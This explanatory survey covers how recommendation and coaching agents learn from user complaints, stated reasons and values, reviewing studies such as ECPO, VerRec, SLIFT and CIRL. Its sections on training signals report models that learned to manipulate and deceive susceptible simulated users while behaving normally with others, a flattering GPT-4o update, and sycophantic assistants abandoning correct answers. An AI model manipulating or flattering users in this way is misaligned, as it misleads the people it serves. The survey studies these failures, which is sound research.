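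If a user has never thought about crowding, the agent could show them two gyms that differ only in how busy they are and ask which they prefer. But if it shows a dirty, crowded gym beside a clean, quiet one, the user may say they hate crowds when they really disliked the dirt. Varying the examples at random across users can reveal this effect. If 70% prefer quiet gyms after seeing one pair and 40% after seeing another, the choice of examples changed that share by 30 percentage points.

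Choice-blindness experiments show that a false account of someone's choice can change what they like. In the Singapore study, when people had to explain a choice, their ratings moved towards the face they had been led to believe they chose. The change lasted minutes but not days or weeks. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the reverse error, in which people rejected the outcome they wanted, with great confidence, when they had reached it through an incorrect action. This too changed their later preferences.

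The swaps matter because they avoid a flaw in older evidence that choosing changes preferences. In the typical study, people rated items, chose between two they had rated similarly, and then rated them again. If the chosen item's rating rose, the choice might have changed the preference, or it might have revealed a liking that the imprecise first rating had missed. Johansson (2013) reports that critics showed the design couldn't separate these explanations. A swap can, because the person comes to prefer something they had just turned down. An agent that sees a user start to like its suggestions faces the same ambiguity, usually without a swap to resolve it.

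Training can lead an agent to steer users without anyone intending it. If a model is rewarded whenever users approve, it can earn more reward by making better suggestions or by making users easier to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025), and the models learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behaved normally with the others. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

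An agent that asks for reasons can easily win approval by suggesting flattering ones. "You put your family first" is more pleasant to accept than "you don't like exercise", whichever is true. Simply asking questions can also raise approval. In the 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered two questions accepted more of the faulty recommendations. A company that trained its agent on acceptance alone would reward it for asking questions, even if the agent ignored the answers.

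### Checks on a stated reason

The agent can check a stated reason by asking the user about a new case. If the user says the gym is too far, the agent can ask, "Would you go tonight if it were five minutes away?" A "no" means that distance isn't the only obstacle. Sieck (1999) reports a 1995 finding by Wilson and LaFleur that analysing the reasons for an action made people's predictions of their own behaviour less accurate and more confident. The agent should therefore ask for the prediction before it asks for an explanation, and treat the prediction as a guess. Morris and colleagues' participants described only choices they had already made, so the results don't show that people can make such predictions well.

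The agent can also compare the reason with what the user does later, as TRACE does when it tests a stated requirement with further suggestions. The comparison is informative only if different reasons predict different choices. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that distance is the user's main concern and a 40% chance that it is price. It offers a near, expensive gym and a distant, cheap one. Someone who cares about distance picks the near gym 85% of the time, and someone who cares about price picks it 20% of the time. If the user picks the near gym, the probability of distance rises to

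(0.6 × 0.85) / (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

If they pick the distant one, it falls to about 0.22. The agent would have learned almost nothing from a gym that was both near and cheap.

Morris and colleagues' results support this check, since most people's reasons closely matched their behaviour. But the team needed 100 choices per person to estimate the weights reliably, and only 40% of participants chose by a full weighted sum, while the rest used shortcuts such as deciding on one feature alone. An agent that fits a weighted sum to a handful of choices could therefore find a conflict with the user's reason when the error is in its own model. It should also give more weight to choices made some days after the user gave the reason. In the jam study, students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just written, possibly because they wanted to look consistent.

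Finally, the agent can show the user what it has concluded and invite corrections. Users can correct errors they notice and are willing to mention, but choice blindness suggests they will miss many. People also overestimate their ability to notice swaps. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that when Johansson's team described the card trick to participants, most were sure they would have spotted it. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) found that warnings helped people detect swaps sooner but not more often.

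The wording of the summary may matter more than a warning. In some choice-blindness experiments, people were more willing to report a swap when the experimenter seemed incompetent, so an agent might get more corrections by admitting it may have misunderstood. It could also put the user's own words next to its interpretation: "You said the gym was too far. I took that to mean nothing over three kilometres on weekdays, but I may be wrong." A user who meant the gym was too far only that evening would then have a specific claim to correct.

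## How well do language-model agents use a complaint?

Suppose a user asks for a quiet gym that costs less than £10 a visit, and the agent suggests one across town. The user says, "That's a bit of a trek." The agent has to recognise this as a complaint, work out that distance is the problem, and look for a closer gym that is still quiet and costs less than £10 a visit. It also has to remember next week that this user doesn't want to cross town, which it could forget even if it did everything else well.

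Developers often train language models with a single score for each reply, which doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. Several recent methods train on the complaint as well as the score.

### Rewriting the reply that disappointed

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, start from a theory in consumer research that satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what the buyer expected. Their method, ECPO, applies this to every reply in a conversation:

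1. An agent built on GPT-4o mini talks to simulated users, each of whom has a target item in mind. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns to imitate the conversations that succeeded.
2. The smaller model then talks to simulated users itself. After each reply, the user gives up to two points for flexibility, two for coherence and one for guidance, and explains the score.
3. If the score is low, another model reads the reply and the explanation, and rewrites the reply with limited changes.
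4. The smaller model trains on each pair of replies, so that the rewritten one becomes more likely and the original less likely.

The last step uses a standard method called direct preference optimization, which minimises

−log σ(β (log a − log b))

Here a is the rewritten reply's current probability divided by its probability before this step, and b is the same ratio for the original reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the ratios affect the loss. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. If the rewritten reply becomes twice as likely and the original half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

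Feng and colleagues tested the agent on 100 conversations about books, 100 about games and 100 about businesses listed on Yelp. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the agent's conversation beat the GPT-4o mini agent's.

| | Found the target (books / games / Yelp) | Win rate (books / games / Yelp) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% / 7% / 22% | 28% / 46% / 38% |
| After imitation | 54% / 41% / 44% | 48% / 42% / 47% |
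| After ECPO | 56% / 41% / 45% | 57% / 56% / 63% |
| ECPO with general advice instead of explanations | 50% / 37% / 42% | 54% / 54% / 48% |

Training on the rewritten replies improved the conversations but hardly changed how often the agent found the right item. This is unsurprising, because the simulated users scored how the agent talked. For the last row, the researchers replaced the explanation of each score with one set of rewriting instructions based on the model's typical faults. The results were worse throughout, which suggests that the specific explanations helped.

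ECPO also needed fewer simulated conversations than two methods that simulated many possible continuations. It used 500, while they used 2,500 and made the agent's conversations worse. Replies with the lowest scores brought the largest improvement per training example.

The rewriting sometimes damaged parts of a reply that had been fine. When GPT-4o compared the two versions, it preferred the rewritten one for coherence in 73% to 90% of cases, but for preserving information in only 58% to 64%. ECPO also does not test the first skill, because the simulated user reports its dissatisfaction after every reply, while a real user may give only a vague response such as "hmm".

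### What words add to a score

An accurate score may not show why a recommendation failed. A recommender might offer a fantasy reader finance books, or fantasy novels they have already read. Both suggestions earn the same low score, but they need different corrections. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this example in *More Than a Score* to motivate VerRec, which adds written feedback to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs.

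The recommender first suggests several items based on what the user has bought. A larger model, playing the user, reads summaries of that person's past reviews and of other people's reviews of a suggested item, then rates the item and writes a short review. The recommender reads this review and makes new suggestions. In one case, it offers *Twilight* to a fan of *The Hobbit* and Harry Potter, the simulated user asks for "less romance and more adventure", and the recommender switches to *The Lightning Thief*.

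Training then rewards any suggestion, first or second, that matches the item the real customer bought next. It penalises wrong suggestions, especially those the recommender rated most likely. The recommender needed the review to find its second suggestion, but it learns to produce that suggestion from the purchase history alone, so it can work without the simulated user after training.

The table shows how often the customer's next purchase was among the recommender's top ten suggestions, out of a catalogue of about 7,000 to 13,500 items.

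| | Phone accessories | Baby products | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.62% | 2.34% | 5.67% |
| Trained with scores only | 4.77% | 2.47% | 5.87% |
| Trained with scores and reviews | 5.25% | 2.79% | 6.23% |

The gains over scores alone are small in absolute terms but amount to 6% to 13% of the earlier success rate. Training took 1.47 times as long.

The researchers also varied the feedback. When the simulated user wrote only "I like it" or "I do not like it", the recommender did about as well as with no written feedback. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a bare "no" to a gym removes little uncertainty. Feedback from a different, randomly chosen user about the same item was worse than none. The recommender therefore benefited from what the complaint said, but only when it came from the user receiving the recommendations.

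VerRec uses complaints only in training, so it doesn't show how well an agent handles a complaint in conversation. Once deployed, it makes suggestions from the purchase history without waiting for a reply.

### Deciding how much to change

Real complaints often mix several points. Suppose a user asks for a workout under an hour, and the agent suggests a 90-minute class. The user replies, "That's too long, I'd rather be somewhere quiet, and what's the weather like tomorrow?" The class exceeds the time limit in the original request, the wish for quiet is new, and the question about the weather isn't feedback.

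SLIFT, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) present in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separates such points before learning from them. Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy the original request, and let V(c) be those that also satisfy point c. A language model gives each point one of three labels:

| Label | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | V(c) = V, so every acceptable answer has this property | Under an hour |
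| Spec | V(c) is a smaller, non-empty part of V | Somewhere quiet |
| Null | The point is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else | Tomorrow's weather |

SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the same model. The Generalist learns from the Fix points. During training, the original model predicts each next word of the logged reply with these points in its input, and the Generalist learns to make the same predictions without them. A penalty discourages other changes to the Generalist. The Specialist learns from the Spec points. It takes the request and the Generalist's answer as input, then either keeps the answer or specifies what to add, in which case the Generalist revises its answer once.

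In conversations with real users, about a fifth of the points were Fixes, more than two fifths were Specs, and the rest were Null. An agent that changed its default behaviour after every complaint would therefore be wrong most of the time.

On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9. A method that learned from each feedback message as a whole reached 49.6. For Ministral3-14B, SLIFT raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, and none of the other methods beat the original model.

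The team also trained the models on real conversations and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows every instruction in a prompt. They removed parts of the method from Ministral3-14B to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Prompts followed in full |
|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% |
| SLIFT | 69.7% |
| One label for the whole message | 67.9% |
| Labels chosen without the original request | 67.3% |
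| No Specialist | 67.3% |
| Specialist trained only on answers that needed a change | 57.6% |

The last version did worse than the original model. Its training data had no examples of answers that should stay unchanged, so it probably changed answers that already followed the instructions. The complete version changed fewer than 20% of answers in every test. The tests used general requests, not recommendations, but a coach could easily make the same mistake by replacing a cheap, quiet gym with an expensive, noisy one because it is closer.

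### When the first suggestion was sound

An agent can also make the wrong change by abandoning a good suggestion because the user objected. Suppose it is 80% sure that a gym suits the user, and that people object to 90% of unsuitable suggestions and 20% of suitable ones. After an objection without a reason, the probability that the gym is suitable is

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

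The gym is still about as likely as not to be a good choice, so the agent should find out more before dropping it.

The right response also depends on what the objection is about. If the user says "I hate that place", they know better than the agent. If they say "it shuts at six", and the agent has just read that it shuts at ten, the agent should mention this and let the user decide. If the agent gave way instead, the user would end up with a worse gym and still be wrong about the closing time.

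Language models have a record of backing down when users object. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues questioned assistants' answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised and dropped answers that had been correct. Those models are long out of date, so the study doesn't show how often current ones would do this. It also used factual questions, where it is easier to tell whether the agent should have kept its answer than it is with a gym recommendation.

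Training on complaints could make the problem worse. Every pair that ECPO trains on favours the rewritten reply over the one the user disliked, so the training data contains no case where the model should have defended its suggestion. VerRec has some protection, because it asks the recommender to revise only "if needed" and rewards it for suggesting the item the customer went on to buy, so a correct first suggestion gets a higher reward than a wrong revision. SLIFT's examples of answers to leave alone also offer some protection, but none of the three teams tested what their agent does when a user objects for a bad reason.

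### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Each complaint adds a requirement to a conversation that has already started, and language models have struggled with this too. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and mathematics into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once.

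The models did nearly as well as usual when they got the same pieces together in one message, so splitting the instructions into pieces did not cause most of the loss. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess the missing details early, propose a complete answer, and then rely on it too heavily. A shopping agent would make the same mistake if it assumed a budget in its first reply and kept to it after the user named another.

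The study used models from early 2025, and newer ones may lose less. An agent can guard against the problem by collecting everything the user has asked for into one list before it searches again. TRACE, the algorithm that tests stated requirements, keeps such a list outside the language model.

### Remembering the complaint next time

To learn from a complaint in the long run, an agent has to recognise later that it applies. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RealPref, a set of long conversation histories for 100 invented users with 1,300 preferences in total. The users reveal their preferences in four ways, from a direct statement to remarks about their experiences spread over several conversations. A model can infer the preference from those remarks only by combining them. After up to about 247,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part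 of a word), the user asks a question to which the preference is relevant.

The seven models tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generally did worse when users hinted at a preference than when they stated it. Scores also fell as the history grew longer. For histories of the same length, scores were lower when unrelated conversations came after the preference than when they surrounded it. A complaint from three months ago is therefore harder to use, both because the history is longer and because unrelated conversations have followed it, especially if the user only hinted at disliking the drive.

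Many models did much better when choosing from a list of answers than when writing their own. Guo and colleagues suspect that models can often pick the right answer from a list by looking for the odd one out. When the models had to write an answer, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped about as much as more elaborate prompts, as long as the model could handle the length of the history. For longer histories, searching for the five most relevant past exchanges and showing them to the model worked better.

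An agent should also get better at serving the same person over time. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated customers, each shopping for ten kinds of product, such as hair gel, then rice, then almonds. For each kind, the agent can ask any number of questions before it recommends a product and gets feedback, for example that the customer wanted something more sustainable. It can still see all the earlier conversations. Two language models had scored every product for every customer from 0 to 100, so the team could calculate the regret of each recommendation.

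GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than picking at random or choosing the highest-rated product, but much worse than a model that could read the customer's full description. The models learned from the answers within a conversation but didn't carry what they had learned over to the next product, and they were no better with the tenth product than with the first.

The team tried to fix this, mostly with the older GPT-4o. Its results did not change significantly whether the feedback was a star rating, a written comment or the exact regret, or when it wrote itself a summary after each conversation. It seemed more confident in its choices by the tenth product, but the choices had not improved.

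One possible explanation is that the conversations contained nothing worth remembering. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times for each product, kept a conversation with good questions, and used it as the starting point for the next product. Regret then fell from product to product. Picking one conversation out of five should improve the results by itself, but about equally for every product, so it doesn't easily explain the steady fall. The agent's questions also became more general. It first asked whether the customer wanted solar-powered or low-voltage products, and by the sixth product it was asking about sustainability and price.

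The instructions told agents to ask as few questions as possible, which may have contributed to the failure. Even so, an agent with a useful memory should have needed fewer questions or made better choices, and these agents did neither reliably.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems*, store lessons in the model's weights instead of its conversation history. Their recommender suggests one item at a time to a simulated user, who accepts or rejects it and gives a reason, for up to five turns. The recommender then writes a short lesson from the session and replays the same session with the lesson in view. If m is the turn on which it first suggested the right item, and m′ is that turn in the replay, the lesson scores

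- +1 if m′ is smaller than m, or +3 if m′ is 1
- 0 if the two are equal
- −1 if m′ is larger than m, or −3 if m was 1

A lesson that brings the right item forward from turn three to turn two scores +1, and one that brings it forward to turn one scores +3. The system keeps only lessons that score above zero. It then trains the recommender to act as if it had seen them, using new sessions in which the recommender made similar mistakes, such as favouring popular items.

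After six rounds, the recommender's final choice from 20 candidates matched the person's actual next item in 19% of sessions about music, 16% about films and 27% about musical instruments. The best alternative, which learned from rewards, did so in 12%, 11% and 19%. In a separate test after the first round, a version that was shown the right items in training but not the lessons did worse, so the lessons contributed. But the lessons are about recommending in general, such as not favouring popular items, and don't cover a particular user's preferences, such as hating to cross town.

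### Do simulated users complain like people?

Nearly all these results come from simulated users, which let researchers run thousands of conversations cheaply. If simulated users' complaints are clearer or more consistent than real people's, agents will perform better in tests than in actual use.

SLIFT provides the most direct comparison of feedback from simulated and real users. A language model checked whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users' feedback met all three criteria in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups' tasks, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%. Li and colleagues think this gap may partly explain why training on real conversations improved answers to similar requests only slightly.

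Simulated users also have trouble predicting what a particular person would accept. Xia and colleagues showed theirs four items, the one the person chose next and three that a standard recommender ranked highly. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of accepted items that were right with the share of right items that were accepted. Even after training, F1 was only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset. A simulated user that accepted everything would score 0.4 if F1 counts only acceptances, because it would be right about one item in four and miss none. The test is somewhat harsh, since the person might have liked the other three items too. Still, a recommender that learns from these simulated users will often receive objections to the item the person wanted.

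VerRec's simulated users did better at predicting ratings. On a five-point scale, their ratings differed from the real ones by an average of 0.58 points for books and 0.83 for phone accessories. But the real raters had already chosen to buy these products, so the comparison doesn't show how well the simulated users would judge a suggestion that someone would turn down.

Other checks show only that a simulated user is believable or consistent. Annotators found ECPO's simulated users more humanlike than an older type of simulated user in all 50 comparisons, but they didn't compare either type with people. In the repeated-shopping test, the simulated customers gave the same answer to a repeated question 94.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues wanted this consistency so that the agent would have something to learn, and they say they don't expect their customers to reflect real ones. Real shoppers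 may form a preference during the conversation or give a reason that isn't the real one, and an agent trained on consistent customers gets no practice with either.

A method trained on simulated users can still help people. Human annotators preferred ECPO's conversations to the GPT-4o mini agent's, especially for flexibility and guidance, but they were only judging the conversations and weren't choosing anything to buy for themselves. Programmers who worked with Sun and colleagues' agent, which was also trained on simulated users, still complained about its questions.

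### What shoppers do after a poor suggestion

Real shoppers can also leave without complaining. In *Shoppers embrace AI assistants but ditch poor advice*, Tarre (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 consumers in the UK and US. Of those who had received irrelevant suggestions from an AI assistant, 69% said they had stopped using it and searched elsewhere. Nosto, which commissioned the survey, sells personalisation software to online shops and so has an interest in this result. If the figure is roughly right, most dissatisfied shoppers stop using the agent, and it can learn only from the complaints of the patient minority who stay.

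Shops can make complaining easier. When OpenAI launched its shopping research feature in ChatGPT in November 2025, users could mark products "Not interested" or "More like this" while it searched. This takes one tap, but "Not interested" doesn't include a reason, so users can also type what is wrong.

*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested. That result could be good or poor, depending on how many products the assistants showed at once and what counted as a rejection. A shopper who sees five pairs of boots and buys one has rejected 80% of the suggestions, but the assistant still helped them find a pair. If the assistant showed one pair at a time, the same rate would mean four failed suggestions in a row before a sale. To judge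 how well an assistant uses complaints, a shop would need to measure how often people accept the next suggestion after explaining what was wrong with the last one.

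## What can such conversations teach an agent about a person's values?

Suppose the user who turned down the gym at seven explains, "I'd miss my son's bedtime, and time with him matters more." The refusal itself ruled out only that session. How much the explanation helps with other suggestions depends on what the agent stores.

| New suggestion | Stored as "no gym at seven" | Stored as "keep evenings free" | Stored as "time with my son comes before exercise" |
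|---|---|---|---|
| A yoga class at seven | No prediction | Refuse | Refuse |
| The gym at noon | No prediction | Accept | Accept |
| The gym at seven while the son is at camp | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| A swim with the son at seven | No prediction | Refuse | Accept |

Only the last version gets the camp and the swim right, because it includes what the evening was for.

The agent can also generalise too far. The user compared bedtime with one gym session, but a language model could easily summarise this as "puts family before health". If a doctor later tells the user to exercise more, an agent relying on this summary might hold back exercise suggestions, even though the user may want to stay healthy for the son's sake. A wider claim covers more situations but goes further from what the user said. The agent should store the narrowest claim that explains the refusal, and widen it only when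 the user's responses in other situations support doing so.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of learning a formal definition. They describe a game between a human and a robot, with these parts:

- the possible states of the world, such as the time of day and whether the son is at home
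- the actions open to each player, such as suggesting and asking for the robot, and accepting, refusing and explaining for the human
- the probability that the players' actions lead from one state to another
- a reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human cares about
- the probabilities of the starting state and of each value of θ, which both players know
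- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The human knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both receive the same reward. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the human wants and helping them get it, without adopting the human's desires as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

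Sharing the reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the team's examples, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Without a robot to teach, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as the human's best choice learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they are equally valuable and makes 50 of both, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

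Similarly, giving a reason for a refusal takes a little more effort now but improves later suggestions. A bare "no" would get the user out of tonight's session, and mentioning the son takes a few seconds longer.

The agent can't be sure that the user is teaching, though. "Too far" may be a carefully chosen lesson or an offhand remark. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes a teaching human literally does better than a robot that expects teaching from a human who isn't teaching. When the agent is unsure, it is therefore safer to take the user literally.

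The game also leaves out much of what makes values hard to learn. It has one human, who knows θ from the start and whose θ never changes, so it doesn't describe people who work out their preferences while deciding.

### Words and corrections as noisy evidence

To learn θ from a conversation, the agent needs a way to calculate how strongly a reply supports one explanation over another. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat whatever a person does in response to a robot as a choice from a set of options, in which better options are more likely. The probability of a particular choice is

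P(c\* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c\*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in C. In the gym case, the symbols have these meanings:

- **c\*** is the user's actual reply, such as "too far".
- **C** is the set of replies the user could have given, including "okay".
- **ψ** links each reply to the plan it would lead to. If a reply could lead to several plans, the agent averages their rewards.
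- **r** is one candidate for what the user cares about. It gives each plan a number.
- **β** measures how reliably the user picks the reply that leads to the best plan. At 0 the reply is random, and at very high values the user almost never errs.

Suppose the agent considers two candidates, that the user wants a short journey or that they want time with their son, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A closer gym would help a little with bedtime, because the user would get home sooner. With β at 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

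| Reply | Plan it leads to | Reward if the journey matters | Reward if the son matters | Chance of the reply if the journey matters | Chance of the reply if the son matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | This gym at seven | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| "Too far" | A closer gym at seven | 2 | 1 | 0.787 | 0.245 |
| "I want to see my son" | This gym at noon | 0 | 2 | 0.107 | 0.665 |

If the user says "too far", Bayes' rule raises the probability that the journey matters to about 0.76. If they mention the son, the probability that the son matters rises to about 0.86.

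The answer "too far" is evidence against the explanation involving the son, because a user who cared about bedtime could have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said that.

The accuracy of the inference depends on the agent's guess about C. A user may never think to mention a child to a fitness app. The real options are then "okay" and "too far", and "too far" raises the probability of the journey only to 0.55. An agent that assumed the longer list would be much too confident. This could easily happen, since few people in Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiment mentioned anyone else unprompted. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the human could leave a robot with a worse goal than a designer would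 have written by hand.

The formula also covers corrections. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a point on its path, ψ determines how the rest of the path should change. Similarly, if the user drags Tuesday's session from seven to noon, the agent has to decide whether to move Thursday's. It can combine a correction with a spoken reason by multiplying their probabilities, if the two are independent once r is known. The kind of response a user chooses is also evidence. Switching off all reminders, instead of moving a session or giving a reason, suggests that a small change wouldn't have been enough. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same approach to six kinds of feedback, including corrections and descriptions.

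### Goals that past behaviour doesn't show

In the 2023 preprint that introduced alignment dialogues, Chen and colleagues argue that agents that help people change shouldn't rely on behaviour alone. A behavioural record covers what someone has done, but users of these agents want help with something they haven't yet managed to do. Someone who has missed nine exercise sessions out of ten leaves the same record whether they dislike exercise or badly want to start. An agent that applied Jeon and colleagues' formula to behaviour alone would take the nine missed sessions as a preference for staying at home, because the formula treats mistakes as random.

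In a conversation, the user can state the goal directly and say what it is for. In the 2026 dissertation, Chen distinguishes this purpose from the activity itself. For example, people go to the gym to lose weight, build muscle, improve their health or meet others. If a user goes for company, the agent can replace a missed session with a football game but not with a solitary workout at home.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a user can more easily understand and challenge advice explained in terms of their own goals and values than a prediction from behavioural data. They add that conversation may reduce the risk of manipulation, drawing on Marijn Sax's argument that health apps can use behavioural data to steer people towards what benefits the company. Manipulation works partly by bypassing a person's decision-making, which a direct question engages. But an agent can also steer people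 through its questions, so this advantage depends on how it asks them.

Focus-group participants often wanted to know why the system didn't just learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues suspect that users face a trade-off between privacy, effort and correct support. Tracking reduces privacy, questions take effort, and an agent that neither tracks nor asks will probably get things wrong. They didn't test whether users see it this way, and they didn't compare an agent that talks with one that learns from behaviour. Their argument shows what a conversation could reveal, but in their studies, many people disliked such questions and most didn't name a value in reply.

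### Storing values as linked facts

When a user does reveal a value, the agent needs to connect it to particular plans. Chen and seven colleagues built a prototype that does this for people with type 2 diabetes. It works in five steps:

1. A scripted dialogue asks about the user's circumstances, preferences and values.
2. The system turns each answer into a fact with a subject, a relation and an object. "I love walking" becomes "Pedro – like – walking".
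3. It adds the fact to a user knowledge graph, a network that also contains the user's blood sugar, weight, appointments and doctor's advice.
4. It looks up a second graph, which contains medical knowledge about diabetes and which treatments suit which patients.
5. A reasoning program compares the two graphs to choose a type of treatment, then uses the user's preferences, values and circumstances to choose an action. If the user needs more exercise, the program might suggest the gym or a walk with family.

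From the gym refusal, the agent could add the facts "gym at seven – overlaps with – son's bedtime" and "user – values – time with son". It could then find every other plan that overlaps with bedtime. If bedtime moved to eight, the agent would need to change only the first fact.

The prototype shows that the parts can work together. The team left evaluation to future work, so nobody knows yet how often the prototype stores the wrong fact or whether its advice suits people better.

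A plain fact such as "user – values – time with son" also has no room for exceptions. Wolff and colleagues, who use a similar kind of explicit reasoning, base their proposed agent on default logic, in which a rule applies unless there is a reason against it. Under one of their rules, the agent suggests a run if it isn't raining and there is no reason not to. "Keep evenings free for the son" could work the same way, with an exception for the week he is at camp. When rules lead to different suggestions, the agent chooses by the user's order of preference. Wolff and colleagues haven't yet worked out how the agent should tell a permanent change from an exception it can forget.

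### Working out what a value means by judging examples

Even a correct entry such as "values respect" doesn't specify what the person considers respectful. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a conversation that helps people work this out by criticising examples.

Their system groups similar examples of an agent's behaviour and shows the user the most typical one from each group. The user says whether the agent behaved respectfully and why. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The user responds, and if their view has changed, they judge the examples again.

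Next, the system looks for the example it finds hardest to judge. The model estimates the probability p₁ that the user would call the behaviour respectful and the probability p₀ that they would call it disrespectful. The uncertainty is

1 − |p₁ − p₀|

An example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2. The user explains their verdict on the example with the highest score. A language model then reads the whole conversation whenever it judges new behaviour. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model, because the transcript replaces a reward function trained on numbers.

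The researchers ran two studies with 30 people in total. In the first, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled farmer treated three others respectfully as it picked apples on a small grid divided into four orchards. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when either choice could harm someone. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. They compared their system with a version that used examples and explanations but left out the reflective part, and with small neural networks trained only on labels.

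| Accuracy | Respectful farmer (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Conversation without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, although the second result was borderline (p = 0.05). The figures for the farmer weight respectful and disrespectful behaviour equally, so guessing would score 50%.

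The farmer study shows that people can mean different things by the same word. Participants relied on 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people used the same set. One person considered only whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, while three others considered seven features each. This explains why pooling everyone's labels was no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, where eight of the nine considered the number of casualties and eight considered traffic rules. The networks beat the reflective conversation by at least 12 points in the car study. The networks in the table received each dilemma as a ready-made list of features, but a network that had to learn from images still reached 67% with one person's labels and 77% with everyone's.

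The conversations needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but they didn't save time. Participants spent an average of 18 minutes talking to the system about the car and 12 minutes labelling all 50 scenarios. At that pace, 30 labels would take about seven minutes and give better predictions than the conversation. For the farmer, the conversation took about twice as long as 30 labels would have, but it gave better predictions of people's judgements.

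Several participants also said in interviews that the model's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. They labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so part of the reflective version's advantage may come from having influenced the judgements it then predicted. Blair and colleagues see the changes as a benefit of reflection, and they may be right, but these results can't show whether participants discovered their own views or adopted the model's suggestions. The system also ran on the long-outdated GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably judge new behaviour more accurately.

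### Turning a short conversation into rules

A transcript is hard for a user to check, and the model has to interpret it again for every decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that condenses the conversation into a short list of rules. CLIPR starts with sample requests and possible responses, such as iced tea, water or coffee for someone who wants a drink with a sandwich, but it isn't told which response the user would prefer. It looks for properties that differ between the responses, asks about those the user hasn't mentioned, and writes rules from the answers.

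An example from the CLIPR paper shows how a rule can be broader than the answer it came from. The agent asks whether the user likes drinks with a meal cold or hot, and the user replies, "Cold, always." CLIPR writes the rule "Always serve drinks cold." This rule leaves out the meal, so a user who likes hot coffee at breakfast time but cold drinks with food might get iced coffee. CLIPR also turns the user's request to avoid caffeine after 2 pm into a rule against caffeine after lunch.

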